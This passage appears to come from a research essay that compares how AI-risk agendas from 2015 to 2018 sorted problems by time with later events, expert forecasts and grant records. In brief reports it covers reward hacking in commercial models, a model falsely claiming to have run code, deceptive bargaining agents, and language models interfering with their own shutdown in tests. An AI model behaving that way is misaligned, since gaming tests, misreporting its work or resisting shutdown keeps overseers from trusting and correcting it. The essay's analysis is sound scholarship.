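Soares and Fallenstein wanted similar foundations for general intelligence. One of their problems began with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 model of learning, in which an agent observes a stream of bits from its environment and predicts the next one. The model treats the agent as separate from its environment, but a real machine is part of the world it learns about and can be altered by it. They asked how the learning problem changes when the agent is part of the environment. Other topics included decision theory and how a machine should reason about a more intelligent one. This work suited logicians but offered little to engineers who wanted to run experiments.

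The agenda's original title was *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In a July 2016 update to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI explained that the new title would help distinguish this work from a second agenda it planned to pursue in parallel. The new name, "agent foundations", described an approach and did not suggest a date.

### What the White House concluded from distance

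In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the US National Science and Technology Council expected general AI, its name for AGI, to be at least decades away. It concluded that "long-term concerns" about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy".

The council's main argument, however, was that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. If that is true, those policies hardly depend on the date. The council thought officials would prepare best by dealing with existing security, privacy and safety risks while also investing in research on longer-term capabilities.

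The argument depends on the claim that the policies are the same. Better security testing is worth having in either case, but research on machines that rewrite themselves might be worth its cost only if such machines are coming, so a government that took the fears seriously would presumably fund more of it. The council allows for some difference by writing "almost" and supporting longer-term research, but it does not compare the two sets of policies in this passage.

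The council's confidence about timing is also hard to reconcile with some of its evidence. In its covering letter, the council called machines of broadly human-level intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years. Yet the report cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level general AI by 2040, 24 years away. The council considered such forecasts highly uncertain, which is a reason to distrust the survey but also to be less sure about the next 20 years.

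Reactions varied among people worried about superintelligence. MIRI called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) and highlighted the recommended research on longer-term capabilities. Bill Hibbard, who had argued in a 2002 book for democratic control over AI's development, complained in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that underestimating AI had led officials to make weak recommendations on transparency and openness.

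In an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quoted, President Obama gave a more direct example of setting priorities partly by time. He thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off and had directed his national security team to worry more about near-term security. But anyone who shared his forecast of changes over "three decades, five decades" might have made the same choice without the words "near-term" and "long-term".

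### Severity under a heading about time

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came from another conference and has 23 short principles. Five are about research, thirteen are listed under "Ethics and Values", and the last five are listed under "Longer-term Issues". The longer-term principles were to avoid strong assumptions about the limits of future AI, plan for advanced AI with suitable care, reduce catastrophic risks, strictly control self-improving systems, and develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

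None of the five principles includes a date. They belong together because they concern very capable systems or very large effects, and the principle on catastrophic risk would apply equally to a system that arrived the next year. The "Ethics and Values" heading covers aligning highly autonomous systems with human values, keeping humans in charge of decisions, and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons. A reader interested in the problem of controlling advanced AI would have to look under both headings.

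In *AI Governance* (2018), Dafoe explicitly selected problems by severity, setting out to cover "extreme risks" from advanced AI. Dafoe divided the field into the technical landscape, politics and ideal governance. Dafoe's four main dangers were totalitarian rule strengthened by AI, war between great powers, systems with the wrong goals, and competition that forces everyone to give up what they value. To show why research was urgent, Dafoe imagined a laboratory realising, only a year after the time of writing, that it could develop superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations within another 6 to 24 months.

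Dafoe also used forecasts differently from the White House. The median expert in a survey put the chance of AI that outperforms all humans at all tasks at about 10% within a decade and 25% within two. Dafoe did not consider such forecasts especially reliable, but he treated them as a reason to start work.

This focus brought in disciplines that Russell and colleagues had left out of their long-term section. Dafoe wanted economic modellers, historians of technology and forecasting specialists to study what AI might become, and made questions about states, companies and public opinion central. Dafoe treated inequality and job losses, which Russell and colleagues had called short-term, as part of the politics of a possible transformation, but still used a time label in one heading on international security, "Near-term Security Challenges".

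In the preface, Dafoe explained that the agenda concentrated on extreme risks because it was for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already gave priority to extreme stakes. The priorities of these readers, including some donors, therefore predated the heading.

The AI Now Institute organised its research by area of social life. Its *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) reviewed recent scholarship on labour and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and ethics and governance. The institute's summary presents these as questions that will shape "our present and near future", but that phrase applies to the whole report and does not separate the problems by time. The chapter on bias covers both the sources of bias and the lack of diversity among people working in AI.

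The *AI Now 2018 Report* (2018) listed "safety and critical infrastructure" as one of the AI Now Institute's four core research areas, alongside bias, rights and labour. The institute thus included safety in its own agenda rather than leaving it to people concerned with superintelligence.

### Sorting by what goes wrong

Two well-known papers grouped problems by the kind of failure or harm. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, studied accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. They examined where in the design process each accident begins, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example.

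The designer may have given the robot the wrong objective. It might then knock over a vase because that is the fastest route (a negative side effect), or switch off its cameras so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). The designer may instead have the right objective but be unable to check often enough whether the robot is meeting it, as when the robot must decide which objects on the floor are rubbish without always asking their owners (scalable oversight). The robot may also go wrong while learning. It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (a failure of safe exploration), or bring methods it learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

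Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligence could make discussions needlessly speculative, and wanted problems that people could experiment on immediately. To limit side effects, a designer might penalise a robot according to how far the room has changed from its starting state. But the robot would then try to prevent every change, including those made by people. A better method compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. Even that can fail, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.

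In distributional shift, a system such as a speech recogniser learns from recordings with one distribution, *p₀*, and then meets recordings with another, *p\**. If the correct transcription of each recording stays the same, an engineer can weight each training example *x* by *p\*(x)/p₀(x)*. For example, if noisy recordings made up 5% of the training data but make up 50% of those in use, each noisy example should count ten times (0.50 ÷ 0.05). The method becomes unreliable when the two distributions are far apart, and engineers need labelled data from the new setting to test its main assumption. Amodei and colleagues therefore proposed building a recogniser that could tell when it was likely to be wrong, and testing it on noisy and accented speech.

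They suggested simulated worlds for other problems. For safe exploration, these would contain hazards that a careless program would run into but a clever one could predict. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one such suite, the AI Safety Gridworlds, which includes a task where an agent must reach its destination without making an irreversible change. These tasks were much easier for an ordinary machine-learning researcher to take up than Soares and Fallenstein's questions, but nobody could be sure that lessons from small simulations would apply to much more capable systems.

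Dropping the time labels did not bring the two communities' subjects together. Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on privacy and fairness, but they defined their own topic as accidents and gave privacy and fairness one line each in a list of related problems that also included security, abuse, transparency and policy. Yet a speech recogniser that fails on unfamiliar accents is unfair to the people who have them, so their own experiment would have been useful to fairness researchers. In the same year, the National Science and Technology Council observed that work on both fairness and safety tries to prevent unintended behaviour.

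*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) listed 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from human-like chatbots, and wider effects on jobs, access and the environment. The 23 researchers, most of them at DeepMind, drew on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies, as well as reports by journalists and civil society groups.

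They marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". These labels describe the evidence and allow a risk to change status without moving to another field. They also traced risks to their origins to find remedies. If a model leaks private data because the data were in its training set, engineers can remove the data, use a training method that protects privacy, or restrict access to the model. Considering the harms together also exposed conflicts between remedies. For example, measures against toxic language can make a model work less well for some social groups.

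Weidinger and colleagues still used time to decide what to leave out. They excluded risks that depended on capabilities several years away or on superintelligence, and referred readers to the literature on existential risk and AI safety for some of these "long-term risks". That was a reasonable limit for a long survey of language models. But a risk from systems somewhat more capable than those of 2021, and well short of superintelligence, could easily have received little attention in either literature. Prunkl and Whittlestone had suspected such a gap.

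### One problem under several labels

A label could depend little on the problem itself, and reward hacking was described as both a short-term and a long-term concern. Russell and colleagues used a simple version, the vacuum cleaner, as a short-term example. MIRI published a selection of the public comments on AI that the White House requested in 2016. In one, Nick Bostrom listed reward hacking among four "shovel ready" topics for addressing "long term concerns". In another, Alex Kozak of X (formerly Google X) recommended working on the same problem to make "better and safer real-world products". *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* describes AI safety as a field focused on long-term risks from AGI, and in the next sentence lists reward hacking among problems for "current and future AI".

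Other problems moved in a similar way. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) links its "implicit long-term agenda" to the law and ethics research that Russell and colleagues had classed as short-term, because both deal with many people or institutions jointly handing decisions to AI systems.

The wording may have affected who was willing to support the work. In another comment to the White House, Stephen Smith of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. But Smith called research on safer AI urgent and wanted the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". Smith considered losing control of an AI system no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. A sceptic could therefore support control research as engineering while rejecting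 the usual argument for it.

None of these headings is evidence that a donor, a student or a laboratory chose differently because of it. The headings also did not always match the funding. Paul Christiano had support from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant programme while helping to write *Concrete Problems*, which deliberately avoided framing its subject as long-term. The following table gives the labels and reasons as the authors presented them at the time.

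| Document | Problem | Label or heading | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Jobs, liability, weapons, privacy | Short-term | AI's growing effects on the economy and law |
| Russell and colleagues | Verification, validity, security, control | Short-term and long-term | Autonomous systems are spreading; human-level AI has a non-negligible chance |
| Soares and Fallenstein | Reliable agents, tolerance of errors, learning values | Three technical challenges | Progress is possible now, few people work on them, and machines cannot safely do it |
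| National Science and Technology Council | Superintelligent AI | Long-term | Decades away, and current policy should be almost the same either way |
| Future of Life Institute | Catastrophic risk, self-improving systems | Longer-term issues | No reason for the heading |
| Future of Life Institute | Value alignment, human control, arms race in weapons | Ethics and values | No reason for the heading |
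| Dafoe | Totalitarianism, great-power war, misaligned AI | Extreme risks | Intended readers give priority to extreme stakes |
| Campolo and colleagues | Labour, bias, rights, governance | Areas of social life, in the "present and near future" | New developments raise pressing social questions |
| Amodei and colleagues | Side effects, reward hacking, oversight, exploration, distributional shift | Accidents, by origin | Researchers can experiment on them now |
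| Amodei and colleagues | Privacy, fairness, security, abuse | Related problems | Important, but a different class from accidents |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Discrimination, misinformation, malicious use and other harms | Six risk areas, each risk "observed" or "anticipated" | A clear structure helps people find remedies |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Risks from much more capable systems | Long-term, and excluded | They depend on capabilities several years away |

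## How the sorting compares with what AI systems later did

By late 2026, eleven years after Russell and colleagues sorted research into short-term and long-term priorities, enough time had passed to compare the two lists with events. Selective examples can easily bias this comparison. A critic of the long-term label can pick the problems that appeared early, while a defender can point out that no machine has taken over the world. The table therefore includes problems that appeared early, appeared late, have only partly appeared, or were present all along. Its dates are for clear early examples, and there may be older ones.

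| Problem | Label around 2015 | In experiments | In deployed systems | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Both | 1998 | By early 2025 | Common and unsolved |
| Deception | Long-term, as part of control | 2017 | By 2025, if false claims about its own work count | Developers test for it |
| Resisting shutdown | Long-term | 2017 | No well-known serious case | Seen in artificial tests |
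| AI improving AI | Long-term | 2016 | By 2025 | Partial, with its size in dispute |
| Finding flaws in software | Short-term | 2016 | 2024 | Widespread, and extended to ciphers |
| Self-driving cars | Short-term | By 2005 | 2020, with no driver | Later than companies promised |
| Bias | Near-term | Before 2015 | Before 2015 | Unsolved |
| Privacy and accountability | Short-term | Before 2015 | Before 2015 | Unsolved |

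### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, is much older than the labels. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle by rewarding it for progress towards a goal. They forgot to penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Russell and colleagues listed a simple case of reward hacking as short-term, and expected machines to tamper with their own reward signals once the machines had become "very capable and general".

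By early 2025, commercial models were doing something between the bicycle example and a machine that seizes control of its rewards, though closer to the bicycle. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the safety report released with the model, described code that passed the specific tests supplied without solving the general problem. Unlike the bicycle, this model was a product that programmers relied on.

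*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, called reward hacking "a critical failure mode" of the most advanced systems and tested whether it leads to broader misbehaviour. The researchers trained models to exploit flaws in coding tasks, and every model scored 0% on the study's main test for such misbehaviour. Suspecting subtler effects, they ran three tests of deception and concluded that reward hacking does cause some misaligned behaviour. In the reward-hacking version of GPT-4o, a pattern of internal activity that they associated with a "toxic persona" had also grown stronger, even though the main test had detected no problem.

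*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests why the problem grew with the models. Developers have to compress what people value into a single score or a pass-or-fail check, and training then favours whatever raises the score, including behaviour that damages the things the score leaves out. Recent models can also reason about how developers evaluate them. On this account, Russell and colleagues were right that greater capability would make the problem worse, but it was never a problem that would begin only in the future.

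### Deception and resistance to shutdown

The 2015 agenda had no heading for deception. It fits under the long-term control problem, because a machine can avoid correction by hiding its actions. A mild form appeared within two years, when Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained programs to bargain over small sets of objects. Some of the programs learned to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a concession.

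By 2025, the question of whether AI systems deceive people applied to products. In April 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code it had no means of running. It is debatable whether this was deception or a confident mistake, since a transcript does not show whether the model in any sense represented its claim as false.

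Russell and colleagues had warned that machines might resist being switched off because that would keep them from finishing their tasks. In 2017 a simple learning program in AI Safety Gridworlds, a suite of small simulated hazards, learned to disable the mechanism that would have interrupted it. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, found that some language models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown in tests, even when instructed to allow it. These were artificial tasks. The models may have behaved this way because training rewarded finishing the job, not because they had a lasting wish to stay on, but that would still be the mechanism Russell and colleagues described.

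Developers' safety reports now routinely cover subjects that would mostly have counted as long-term research in 2015. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered a model's ability to do AI research alongside risks from weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and added an exploratory approach to misalignment. Eleven months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had sections on loss of control, cheating, and whether the model could recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

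The agenda had linked its long-term problems to machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, but mild versions of those problems appeared in far weaker systems. The mistake was more about how capable a system must be to show these problems than about timing, so a better forecast of when human-level AI would arrive would not have corrected it.

### Flaws in software and ciphers

The short-term list included the search for exploitable flaws in code, and that placement proved correct. In 2016 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a contest in which programs attacked one another's software and repaired their own. In November 2024 Google announced that an AI agent had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database.

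Neither list mentioned AI finding mathematical flaws in the ciphers themselves. The closest remark in the agenda was that, from a cryptographic perspective, defenders seemed to have the advantage over attackers. That is harder to take for granted after Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two attacks found by Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models.

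The first was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard intended to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians knew that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would permit a faster attack, but not whether anyone could find one in the lattice HAWK uses. The model found one. For the smallest keys, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Users would need keys twice as long to restore the old level of security, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

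The work took about 60 hours and $100,000, and the researcher who supervised it was not an expert in lattice cryptography. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme. No product used it, and Wetmore (2026) argued in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that the review process had worked as it should. People had also broken candidates late in such competitions before, including SIKE, which took an hour to break on a laptop.

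The second attack was on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. It targets a version of AES-128 that scrambles its input in seven rounds instead of the full ten, and it is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack on that version. It is still impractical, since an attacker would need the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. The model found the attack in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it.

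This ability appeared quickly. Anthropic writes that a year earlier language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. By July 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported, five models had each broken between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes in a new set of 191 tasks, along with six to twelve full-strength ones. Anyone listing imminent AI risks in mid-2025 would have had little direct evidence that this one was a year away. Even Claude, which made the discovery, had forecast it badly. In early runs on AES, it wrote that there was "nothing easy to find" and gave up.

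### AI that helps to build AI

The long-term list included recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. This is the idea behind I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Russell and colleagues quoted a 2008–09 panel of the main American AI association. The panel's members were sceptical about such an explosion but still thought it worth researching.

Small pieces of the process came early. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used one neural network to design others. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that improves computer code, had sped up one important operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

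Experts disagreed about where such work was leading. CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, reported on a July 2025 workshop in *When AI Builds AI*. According to the report, some observers see AI's growing role in research as evidence that full automation is coming, possibly with rapid acceleration, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting specialists and ten "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting contests), partly to find out where they disagreed. People still disagreed after measurements improved, because they drew different conclusions from the same results.

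Two statements from Google DeepMind show how hard the question is to settle. In October 2026, the company reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and found that AI was automating some components while humans remained involved. On 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In that article, the phrase covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

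Both statements could be true. Suppose a team spends 20% of its time on debugging and AI makes debugging five times faster. Debugging then takes 4% of the original time and everything else still takes 80%, so the team works about 19% faster overall. Engineers would feel a very large change in their daily work, but someone measuring the pace of the whole laboratory could easily miss the 19% gain among the effects of new chips, new staff and luck. This invented example shows only that the two statements are compatible, not that either is accurate. The company also had reasons to make each one. A safety report that found rapid acceleration might oblige it to add precautions, while a chief executive who talks about self-improvement makes its products sound impressive.

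Good's version requires each generation of AI to make the next one arrive sooner, not just to help. Neither statement establishes that. Evidence for it would be a series of models for which the time needed to make an equal gain kept falling while computing power and staff stayed about the same.

### Near-term problems that did not end

Bias, privacy and accountability were already problems when people labeled them "near-term", and they remain unsolved in late 2026. The label refers only to when a problem begins, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the problem will soon be over.

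Part of the difficulty with bias is mathematical. In 2016 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that a risk score cannot treat two groups equally in every sense if the predicted event is more common in one of them. Suppose a court uses a tool to predict who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people each, and that 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second will do so. In both groups, the tool flags 70% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. Those rates are the same for both groups, but the rate of false alarms is not. In the first group, the tool flags 350 people correctly and about 233 wrongly, so it wrongly flags 47% of the 500 who would not reoffend. In the second group, it flags 210 correctly and 140 wrongly, so it wrongly flags only 20% of the 700 who would not reoffend.

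Equalising the false alarms would break one of the other two equalities. A more capable system that predicted more accurately would narrow the gap, but unless its predictions were perfect, somebody would still have to decide which kind of equality matters most.

Work on privacy has no obvious end date either. Russell and colleagues asked how AI's ability to interpret camera footage, phone calls and emails should interact with the right to privacy, and the question comes up again with every more powerful system. In 2025, AlgorithmWatch was still asking policymakers to pay attention to accountability. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), a set of ten priorities for AI research and policy, kept the division by time, but its title at least included a category for lasting problems like these.

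Self-driving cars were the standard example of a technology expected soon, but they arrived later than predicted. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for taxi services by 2021, but the self-driving company it backed closed in 2022. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but five years later such services covered only parts of some cities.

Legal questions about self-driving cars arose before most of the cars were on the road. Russell and colleagues had warned that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, car makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and prosecutors later charged the human safety driver but not the company. It was reasonable to call research on liability short-term, even though the technology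 came later than predicted.

### What has not happened

No AI system is known to have escaped human control permanently, and none has caused a disaster on the scale the AI safety community fears. Machines have not replaced human workers in every occupation. The slow collapse in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario has not occurred, although that scenario is set in 2040. People dispute whether an intelligence explosion has begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that several industry leaders thought AI had begun to speed up its own development.

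This absence is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Bostrom's argument concerned machines far more capable than people, and believers and doubters alike would expect no takeover before such machines exist. It counts more heavily against anyone who expected a catastrophe from the systems of 2023 or 2024. The failures in tests show that some of the mechanisms are real, but a model that cheats on a programming exercise is much easier to catch and retrain than one with wide control over a company or an army would be. People still disagree about how the risk grows between those two cases.

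### How the forecasts moved

Since 1972, when Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London, researchers have asked experts when they expect human-level AI. Most people in Michie's poll thought it would take at least 50 years, until about 2022 or later, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). In later surveys, researchers asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%. The questions differed between surveys, so the table gives the predicted event as well as the date.

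| Survey | Event | Even chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, four groups of experts | A machine does most jobs as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 | About 27 to 37 |
| 2016, machine-learning researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019, machine-learning researchers | Machines do every, or almost every, task people can do | 2060 | 41 |
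| 2022, AI researchers | As in 2016 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023, AI researchers | As in 2016 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026, panel of AI experts | AI beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | 24 |

The first row comes from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Their respondents also expected superintelligence within 30 years of human-level machines. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh criticised the sample because only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. The conference attendees were also the most willing to respond. Walsh suspected that other specialists would be more cautious.

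Katja Grace and colleagues avoided that problem in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) by writing to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Some of the 352 who replied estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their combined forecast gave this an even chance within 45 years. Others estimated when machines could do every job better and more cheaply, and their forecast was 122 years. The two events are nearly the same, yet changing the wording moved the answer by 77 years, much further than any later survey moved the date for doing every task.

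The median forecast for human-level machine intelligence hardly changed for several years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a survey in late 2019, gave 2060. Respondents who had also answered in 2016 moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. A 2022 survey by Grace and colleagues also gave 2060. A year later, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the forecast was 2047, and the date for automating every occupation had moved 48 years closer, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2022 respondents had already given a 10% chance of machines that could do every task by 2029, only seven years away, which the median alone doesn't show.

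The 2016 survey also reduces the risk of picking convenient examples, because its 32 narrower milestones were chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. The median forecasts put 20 of them within ten years, and the forecasts erred in both directions. Respondents expected that in under six years robots would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee, but laboratories were still working on this in 2025. They put the routine proof of publishable mathematical theorems about 43 years away, but Anthropic listed several open problems that AI models from three companies had solved by July 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. The milestone also required a machine to think of the theorems by itself, so AI had not clearly met all of it, but a large part had come more than thirty years early.

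The latest survey in the table is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this by 2100. Assuming it happens by then, experts put the date at 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. Superforecasters put the date at 2047. Combining the experts' answers gives a 20% chance by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25), 40% by 2050, and 50% by some time in the late 2050s, though these figures are approximate because they combine medians from two questions.

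The question was when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which adds another delay because people may not agree until some time after it arrives. Asking forecasters to predict the panel's opinion has caused confusion before. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics pointed out an error about an earlier question of this type.

The same experts probably underestimated how fast AI would improve in the following months. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, with 80% reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, so 84% of the growth expected by December had appeared in under three weeks. One measurement on software tasks is weak evidence about whether AI can replace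 judges or nurses' managers, but it makes a median forecast of 2050 seem less reliable.

Laboratory leaders expect AGI much sooner than the experts do. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind, told people that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity", Axios reported. An essay that onexerxes quotes in *Framework for frontier AI and dawning of a new age* uses the same phrase and says AGI is "probably only a few short years away". The essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, with no test of cost or commercial availability, so part of the gap with the experts comes from different definitions. The leaders know about unreleased models, which should make them better informed, but they also gain customers and investors from short forecasts.

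Opinion outside the laboratories has shifted back and forth. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes how many experts pushed back their estimates of when AGI would arrive during 2025, then reversed within months. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

### Three kinds of mistake

Some predicted dates were wrong, and Ford's promise of a driverless taxi by 2021 is a clear case because it was specific and the company knew how much work remained. Such mistakes are a reason to forecast better and to record who was right. They are not a reason to stop sorting problems by time, since a corrected date would have sorted the problem correctly.

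Another mistake is to assume that a problem belongs to one period. Reward hacking occurred in a bicycle simulation in 1998 and in commercial models in 2025, and it may occur in much more capable systems later. Bias and privacy will still be problems after any date that a funder could reasonably call near-term. Even with perfect forecasts of AGI, someone who labelled each of these problems only near-term or only long-term would have been wrong. Amodei and colleagues avoided this mistake by grouping research according to what goes wrong, but their grouping does not show how urgent each problem is.

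Other dates turned out wrong but were reasonable on the evidence of the time. Three large surveys between 2016 and 2022 put human-level AI around 2060, with no clear trend towards earlier dates. A foundation that in 2019 was planning for 2060 was at fault only if it ignored the chance of early arrival, which the same surveys reported. It was similarly reasonable not to expect the cryptographic attacks of 2026, since even the direct evidence from 2025 pointed against them.

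Of these mistakes, only the assumption that a problem belongs to a single period could come mainly from the labels. A bad forecast misleads people whatever they call the problem. But labels can also preserve a forecast after the evidence has changed. The survey date moved 13 years between 2022 and 2023, while a heading written in 2015 stays the same until somebody rewrites it. Russell and colleagues largely avoided assuming a single period, because they put the same four technical problems in both periods and argued for starting work on both at once. Readers who knew only that a topic was "long-term" were more likely to make that mistake.

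## Grant records of funders concerned with advanced AI

Unlike a research agenda, a grant program has to turn proposals away, so its records can show whether time labels affected funding decisions. For funders concerned with advanced AI, the first large set of records dates from 2015, when the Future of Life Institute began to give away $10 million from Elon Musk.

### Current and advanced systems in the first round

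The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) invited proposals on a wide range of subjects, including software verification, liability, autonomous weapons, privacy, employment and education. Its main selection rule, which used time labels, gave priority to research that would help keep AI beneficial even if it came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". Applicants could meet this rule by studying either advanced AI or near-term problems whose solutions were likely to be important first steps towards long-term solutions.

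According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), about 300 researchers asked for a total of $105 million, and 37 teams won grants. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to Musk's money. The total awarded is uncertain, because the annual report gives $7.1 million but the grants it lists add up to $6.70 million, and the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million.

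The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarizes each project, so the money can be sorted by subject. The table below counts a project under advanced AI if its summary is mainly about machines at or above human level, or about how people might build or prepare for them. It counts a project under current systems if the summary is mainly about software, robots, weapons, markets or jobs as they were in 2015 or soon would be. Eight projects fit neither description.

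| Subject | Projects | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current systems: law, ethics and economics | 6 | $828,000 | 12% |
| Current systems: robustness, security and other technical work | 12 | $2,135,000 | 32% |
| Advanced AI | 11 | $2,564,000 | 38% |
| Both, or unclear | 8 | $1,178,000 | 18% |
| Total | 37 | $6,705,000 | 100% |

Michael Wellman, for example, received $200,000 to study how trading algorithms could destabilise financial markets. Heather Roff received $136,918 to study human control of autonomous weapons, which Roff called "a pressing issue now". Among the projects on advanced AI, Ramana Kumar's received $36,750 for toy programs that reason about whether to change their own code. Stuart Russell's grant of $342,727, the largest for a single research project, is one of the eight unclear cases. Russell wanted machines to learn what people value by watching them,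 which would be useful both in an ordinary household robot and in a machine that reasons better than its owner.

Someone else might sort several of these projects differently. If all eight unclear projects counted as advanced AI, its share of the money would rise from 38% to 56%, and if they all counted as current systems, the share for current systems would be 62%. The programme grew out of worry about superintelligence, but in either case it spent at least 44% of its money on current systems. Nick Bostrom's $1.5 million grant for a policy research centre at Oxford and Cambridge makes up 59% of the money for advanced AI, and without it the advanced share falls from 38% to 20%.

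None of the 37 summaries is mainly about discrimination by algorithms. Russell and colleagues had left that subject out of the agenda that the institute used as its guide to suitable topics. Reviewers may have rejected proposals on discrimination, or nobody may have sent any. The institute published only the winners and the number of applicants, so we can't tell which happened.

One of the grants gave Owen Cotton-Barratt $119,670 to model how the AI safety community should divide its effort between an early and a late arrival of human-level AI. He noted that people are better at solving problems close at hand, which may draw too much effort to them. But he also noted that work that would matter only if such AI arrives soon has to be done now, whereas later researchers can still help prepare for a late arrival.

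### A second round for AGI only

The Future of Life Institute narrowed its rules for the next round. In its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), the institute noted that many new groups and funders had entered the field since 2015, but that many of them worked on "immediate or relatively short-term issues". It therefore required applicants to address AGI directly or explain why their work was a "necessary stepping stone" towards making AGI safe. In 2015, a near-term problem had only needed to be a likely first step.

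The Future of Life Institute's 2018 grant round is the clearest case in these records of a time label being used in the reasoning behind an eligibility rule. Wellman's study of trading algorithms would have needed a new argument to qualify, and the institute warned that it would reject existing research programmes that applicants had merely recast to fit the theme. According to the institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for $47 million. Ten shared $2 million, so about one in 18 succeeded, compared with one in eight in 2015.

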